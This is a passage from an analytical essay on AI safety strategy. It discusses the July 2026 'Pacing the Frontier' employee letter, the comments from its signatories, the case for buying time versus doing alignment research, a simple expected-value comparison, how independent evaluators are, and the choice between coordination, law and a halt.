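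Outsiders can also publish information that companies would rather not publicise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic came first with only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, so developers do sometimes improve between editions. But the reviewers found that all four leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause despite the public grading.

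### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The employees' letter of 28 July 2026 is the best test of what outsiders can do. Two non-profits gave it organisational support: Guidelight AI Standards, which Steven Adler co-founded, and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI legislation. A developer could not easily have done the same, because its rivals' staff would have been signing a competitor's petition.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement of only a few sentences. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They therefore ask the US government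 to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day shows 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed, and Zvi Mowshowitz called xAI's absence conspicuous in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

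He also reproduces a count from that evening, which compares signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 at DeepMind | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. For instance, some of Google's signatories work outside DeepMind, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower. Still, the signatories were a small minority of staff, though an unusually senior one.

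Mowshowitz credits the wording for attracting so many senior people. It separates preparing to slow down from actually slowing down, avoids the words "pause" and "shutdown", and doesn't spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. People who disagree about all of these points could therefore sign it.

### What the signatories disagreed about

The signatures are weak evidence of agreement about pacing. Seventy of the first signatories left comments, and some had doubts about what it would involve or whether it would be needed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what deliberate pacing means. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song,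 a vice-president at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed" and wrote that the world may never need it.

Others worried about who would control a slowdown. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, wrote that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought that American developers could coordinate fairly easily and that the larger danger was an arms race with China.

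Some signatories wanted more than the letter asked for. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation immediately. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Zachary Kenton of Google gave the reason closest to differential acceleration, that extra time would let researchers develop better ways to oversee AI.

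The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they would support any particular slowdown. The comments suggest that many signatories would not sign a letter that asked for one.

### What the letter achieved

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that progress may one day be so fast "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". But neither company needed persuading, because OpenAI had helped to word the letter and Anthropic had called in June for the option of a coordinated slowdown. The timing of later events helps to show which of them the letter could have caused.

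| Date in 2026 | Event | Did the letter contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Representative Ted Lieu introduces the AI Kill Switch Act | No, the bill came first |
| 5 August | The AI Futures Project publishes proposals for pacing | Yes, they respond to the letter |
| August | The Institute for Progress examines the case for pacing | Yes, it analyses the letter |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay and rivals endorse it | Possibly |
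| October | The White House's Super Intelligence Force commissions a report on AI risk | Unknown |

The letter clearly prompted other people to work out what pacing would involve. Its contribution to the September endorsements is much harder to judge, because the Hugging Face attack came before both. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned that month in protest at the race. He wrote in his resignation post that warning shots like the attack had made pacing agreements more viable, and did not mention the letter as a factor.

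The letter may have worked partly by changing what rivals expect of one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the concern and knows that others do too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing intermediate levels of danger could either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Seeing a rival's chief scientist among the signatories could shift that expectation slightly. However, a chief scientist gives up almost nothing by signing, and the signature doesn't bind the company.

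The government had not clearly granted the request by December. At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force asked for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and for ways to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Incident reports would be useful to a pacing agreement, but they are much less than an international effort to build tools for one. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported in September that policymakers elsewhere had also reacted to Amodei's essay without any consensus.

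The letter probably took its organisers little effort compared with a research programme, and it produced new evidence about insiders' views. Nobody knows whether it delayed a dangerous capability.

### Why safety advocates once avoided this work

Four years earlier, such a letter would have surprised most people in AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain their reluctance in a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil executives and environmental campaigners go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety was similar because people worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had invested in them.

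He gave several reasons for not confronting these companies. A shaming campaign would mostly affect companies that can be shamed, which would give less careful ones the lead. He illustrated this with made-up dates, asking whether readers would prefer that OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The companies also funded good safety research and gave researchers access to their models, and might stop doing both if confronted. Most AI researchers felt neutral or positive about safety, but confrontation could lead them to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

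The last of these fears now looks exaggerated, since more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement about slowing their own work. But the statement was a mild request that their employers supported, so it doesn't show how they would react to a campaign against those employers. The worry about less careful rivals has held up better. Meta, which Alexander used as his example under its old name, is close to the frontier, and its head rejects industry-wide coordination.

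Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded very hard. When he told people who work on AI policy this, they asked whether it was harder than aligning superintelligence, and he conceded that it was not.

Katja Grace developed that reply in her December 2022 essay for AI Impacts. She saw a double standard in people who would happily try to design a safe superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She had no firm view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI down was worthwhile, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

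Grace argued that restraint is ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Scientists have barely pursued human cloning in any country, even without an explicit international treaty. She also argued that coordination doesn't require a world government, since nearly everyone avoids eating sand simply because they understand that it is a bad idea. She listed similarly ordinary ways to slow AI, including persuading funders, demonstrating dangers, restricting computing power, and helping developers agree in advance on when to pause.

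Governments and developers have since tried several items on that list, so slowing AI down is no longer an eccentric idea. Her suggestion that economic pressure is weaker than people assume has held up less well. Developers paused in 2026, at some cost, but Anthropic also withdrew a pledge because of its competitors. The sand example applies only when people agree that the thing is bad for them. Developers still disagree about how dangerous their next model is, and those who think the danger is small have good commercial reasons to build it.

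### Should researchers buy time instead?

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made the most direct argument for moving alignment researchers into what they called "buying time". They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were doing this work and recommended 40–60%. They assumed that artificial general intelligence was 5 to 15 years away and that alignment was hard.

Larsen and colleagues mainly argue that a delay helps everyone who works on alignment, whereas a researcher adds only one person's work. Suppose there are 300 alignment researchers of equal ability, and one of them has four working years left before the dangerous capability arrives. If that person delayed it by five days, the others would gain about four years of work in total, enough to make up for that person doing no research. Larsen and colleagues also thought the best researchers were more than 50 to 100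 times as valuable as the median one, which strengthens the case for an average researcher to work on giving the best ones more time.

They also valued time at the end more than time at the start, because by then researchers would understand the problem better, know what kind of system they had to align, and have AI assistants. They thought a year of alignment research with such assistants might be worth 5 to 10 years without them.

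A reader called Linch objected to the post *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* in its comments. With perhaps 300 people working on alignment and 30,000 on capabilities, adding one person to alignment increases that group by 1/300, but removing one from capabilities shrinks that group by only 1/30,000. Buying time would then be about 100 times less efficient than alignment research, unless a person happened to be 100 times better at it.

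The two calculations differ because Linch imagines slowing researchers one at a time, while Larsen and colleagues imagine changing a whole company's policy. The events of 2026 support the second view in one respect, since a few executives held up entire training runs. But OpenAI's pauses followed accidents and its own safety work, so little of the credit belongs to outreach. The pauses also gained very little time. If Lifland is right that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an outsider who caused that delay alone would have given the field roughly two years of research, about half of what the outsider gave up over the four years.

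Larsen and colleagues expected developers to slow down once they took the danger seriously and had something concrete to do about it. Most of the developers' leaders now say they take it seriously, and evaluations and safety frameworks have given them concrete steps to take. Yet concern among developers was evidently not enough by itself, since the Future of Life Institute found them weakening their promises in the same year that they signed letters about pacing.

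The post also strongly supported a small team under Beth Barnes that wanted to build tests for dangerous models, and that choice has held up well. The team became METR. In the post's best case, an alarming test result would make several developers slow down, perhaps for years. METR has not achieved that, but it now supplies much of the independent evidence about what frontier models can do.

Recent progress in automated research also strengthens the case for moving some people to coordination work. Chen and colleagues' agents found better fixes for known failures than people did, which makes an average researcher who does that work easier to spare than in 2022, but not one who designs new tests.

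Larsen and his co-authors also acknowledged that slowing the more careful developers could let a reckless one win. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against it. They guessed that the careful developers led such rivals by more than six months, which would comfortably cover the short delays of 2026 but not the long ones they wanted.

### What the same effort might achieve

In the 10-unit example, alignment researchers complete 2 units a year for 4 years, or 8 of the 10 they need. Suppose an organisation could spend its budget either on research that is certain to raise the researchers' speed by 5%, or on coordination that has a 5% chance of delaying the dangerous capability by a year.

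The research adds 0.4 units. The coordination adds 2 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, which averages 0.1 units. If every unit reduces the risk by the same amount, the research is therefore four times as good. But if the tenth unit makes AI safe and the earlier ones do nothing, 8.4 units are no better than 8, and only the coordination could prevent a disaster.

That second case assumes that someone knows exactly how much work is needed, which nobody does. Suppose instead that the requirement is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 14 units. With 8 units done, researchers have a 25% chance of having done enough. Each extra unit, up to 14, raises that chance by 12.5 percentage points, so the benefit no longer depends on completing one particular unit.

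| Assumption about risk | Gain from research | Gain from coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit helps equally | 0.4 units | 0.1 units on average |
| Only reaching 10 units helps | No chance of reaching 10 | 5% chance of reaching 10 |
| The requirement is between 6 and 14 units | 5 percentage points | 1.25 percentage points |
| The requirement is between 12 and 20 units | None | None |

So even if alignment has a threshold, uncertainty about where it is puts research ahead again. Coordination would need a 20% chance of success, not 5%, to match it. In the last row, where far more work remains, a year isn't long enough to help, and neither option is worth much. Someone who believes that much work remains has a reason to aim for a delay of many years, even if the chance of getting one is small.

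A smaller but more certain success wouldn't necessarily change the ranking. If coordination were guaranteed to secure Amodei's longer waiting period for every developer, the two months Lifland expects it to add would be worth a third of a unit, slightly less than the 0.4 from research. A guaranteed 5% increase for the whole field is also a lot to expect from one organisation's budget, so these figures overstate the value of both options.

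Safety research and coordination make each other more useful, but the calculation treats them as alternatives. If research has raised the pace to 2.1 units a year, reaching 10 units requires a delay of about nine months instead of a year. Faster safety progress can also make restraint easier to sustain. And some people can do only one of the jobs well. An interpretability researcher may be a poor negotiator, and a competition lawyer will contribute more to the terms of an agreement than to a test for deception.

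Coordination can also do harm. Suppose it has a 2% chance of shortening the available time by a year, perhaps because it slows a careful developer and lets a careless one take the lead. That lowers the expected gain by 0.04 units, to 0.06. Research can backfire too, as RLHF may have done, so an organisation should lower its estimates of the gain from both coordination and research.

### Independence and credibility

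An organisation that brings rival developers together needs all of them to keep working with it, which gives it a reason to hold back criticism. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access have the same reason. Appia has a similar problem from the start, because OpenAI supports the body that will write criteria for judging companies like OpenAI.

Encode AI's conduct suggests the pressure is bearable. It helped organise a letter that Amodei signed, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, still attacked the federal draft that Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting. Adler has also kept criticising developers for wasting the time their slowdowns provide. Neither seems to depend on a developer for access to models, so it is probably easier for them to be frank than it is for an evaluator.

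Working with developers can also make them look more careful than they are. OpenAI endorsed the letter in July, although its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation and began with more than $100 million.

The vagueness of "pacing" makes this worse. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) supports the idea but says the aim is to test models more carefully before release, not to slow the AI race itself. On that reading, developers could claim to be pacing while their capability research continued at full speed. An organisation that endorses pacing should say what it wants developers to slow down, by how much, and who will check.

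### The Stanford Review's allegations

Campaigning for a slowdown has also made safety organisations a political target. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleges that effective altruists planned to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and that they used the Hugging Face attack, the letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and its donors fund much of AI safety.

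The article relies mostly on connections. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, used to work for a philanthropic fund that received money from the charity of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange. Encode AI has received support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The article also links the movement to the founders of METR and Redwood Research and to the people who investigated the attack. As evidence of a planned media campaign, it notes that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, and that Calvin was among the first to share the announcement.

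The people named in the article are not known to have responded publicly. The facts it gives, if accurate, are consistent with people who know one another, share funders and cooperate on publicity. They don't show that anyone deceived the signatories or exaggerated the attack, which OpenAI itself disclosed. Newspapers often prepare an interview before a source goes public. The organisers had also disclosed their support for the letter, which the article quotes. The article also misdescribes the letter as a call to slow AI development, when it asked for the tools to do so. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity, which makes financial gain a less likely motive.

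The allegations still point to a real weakness. If the same few donors support the group that organises a letter, the group that investigates an accident and the group that drafts the law, opponents can claim that all three express a single opinion. This harms evaluators most, because their value depends on developers and politicians believing that they would report good news as readily as bad. Evaluators could reduce the risk by staying out of campaigns and publishing their funding, and donors could avoid asking the same organisation to both evaluate and campaign.

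A backlash can also come from abroad, since Chinese state media have already treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Safety organisations with Chinese partners have more to lose from such a backlash than those that work only in Washington.

### Research, coordination, law or a halt

People who favour research often do so because it doesn't depend on anyone else's consent. A good test for deception is useful whether or not rivals agree to slow down. Larsen and colleagues themselves wanted people with promising ideas about the hardest problems to keep pursuing those ideas. Research is the natural choice for an organisation that believes partial progress reduces risk and that developers will adopt its findings.

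Those who favour coordination think developers can start before governments are ready. Schulman wanted them to design mechanisms voluntarily. Until the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, would have opposed forcing a slowdown because the tools were poor and the time wasn't right. But he wanted to prepare for one, improve transparency and shift resources into alignment, because there wouldn't be time to build good tools during a crisis. This supports work on verification and planning more strongly than trying to broker an agreement immediately.

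Supporters of binding law doubt that any of this will last without penalties. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the advocacy group Guardrails Action warned candidates they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. Lifland and colleagues also favour starting with domestic regulation. A law binds Meta and xAI as well as the companies that sign letters, and it avoids most of the antitrust problem. But to get one passed, safety organisations have to win votes against opponents with far more money.

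That disadvantage had shrunk by the autumn. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and that pro-safety political committees had become a major source of campaign money. Professional politics may therefore need a small non-profit's help less than it did. Vael Gates, who used to run an advocacy group, argues that grassroots campaigning needs that help more. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) calls such campaigning arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety given its urgency, and wants donors to provide money within weeks. The post is partly an appeal for the groups it lists, which wrote most of their own descriptions, so it is better evidence of what they want than of what they achieve.

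Some people want to stop AI development altogether. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote under the letter that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Supporters of a halt tend to believe that alignment needs far more work than a year or two could cover, as in the last row of the table. If they are right, the modest agreements that developers are willing to discuss will fail even if everyone keeps them. Carroll signed to start building trust and infrastructure early, since a ban, like a speed limit on development, would need inspectors, definitions and measurements of computing power.
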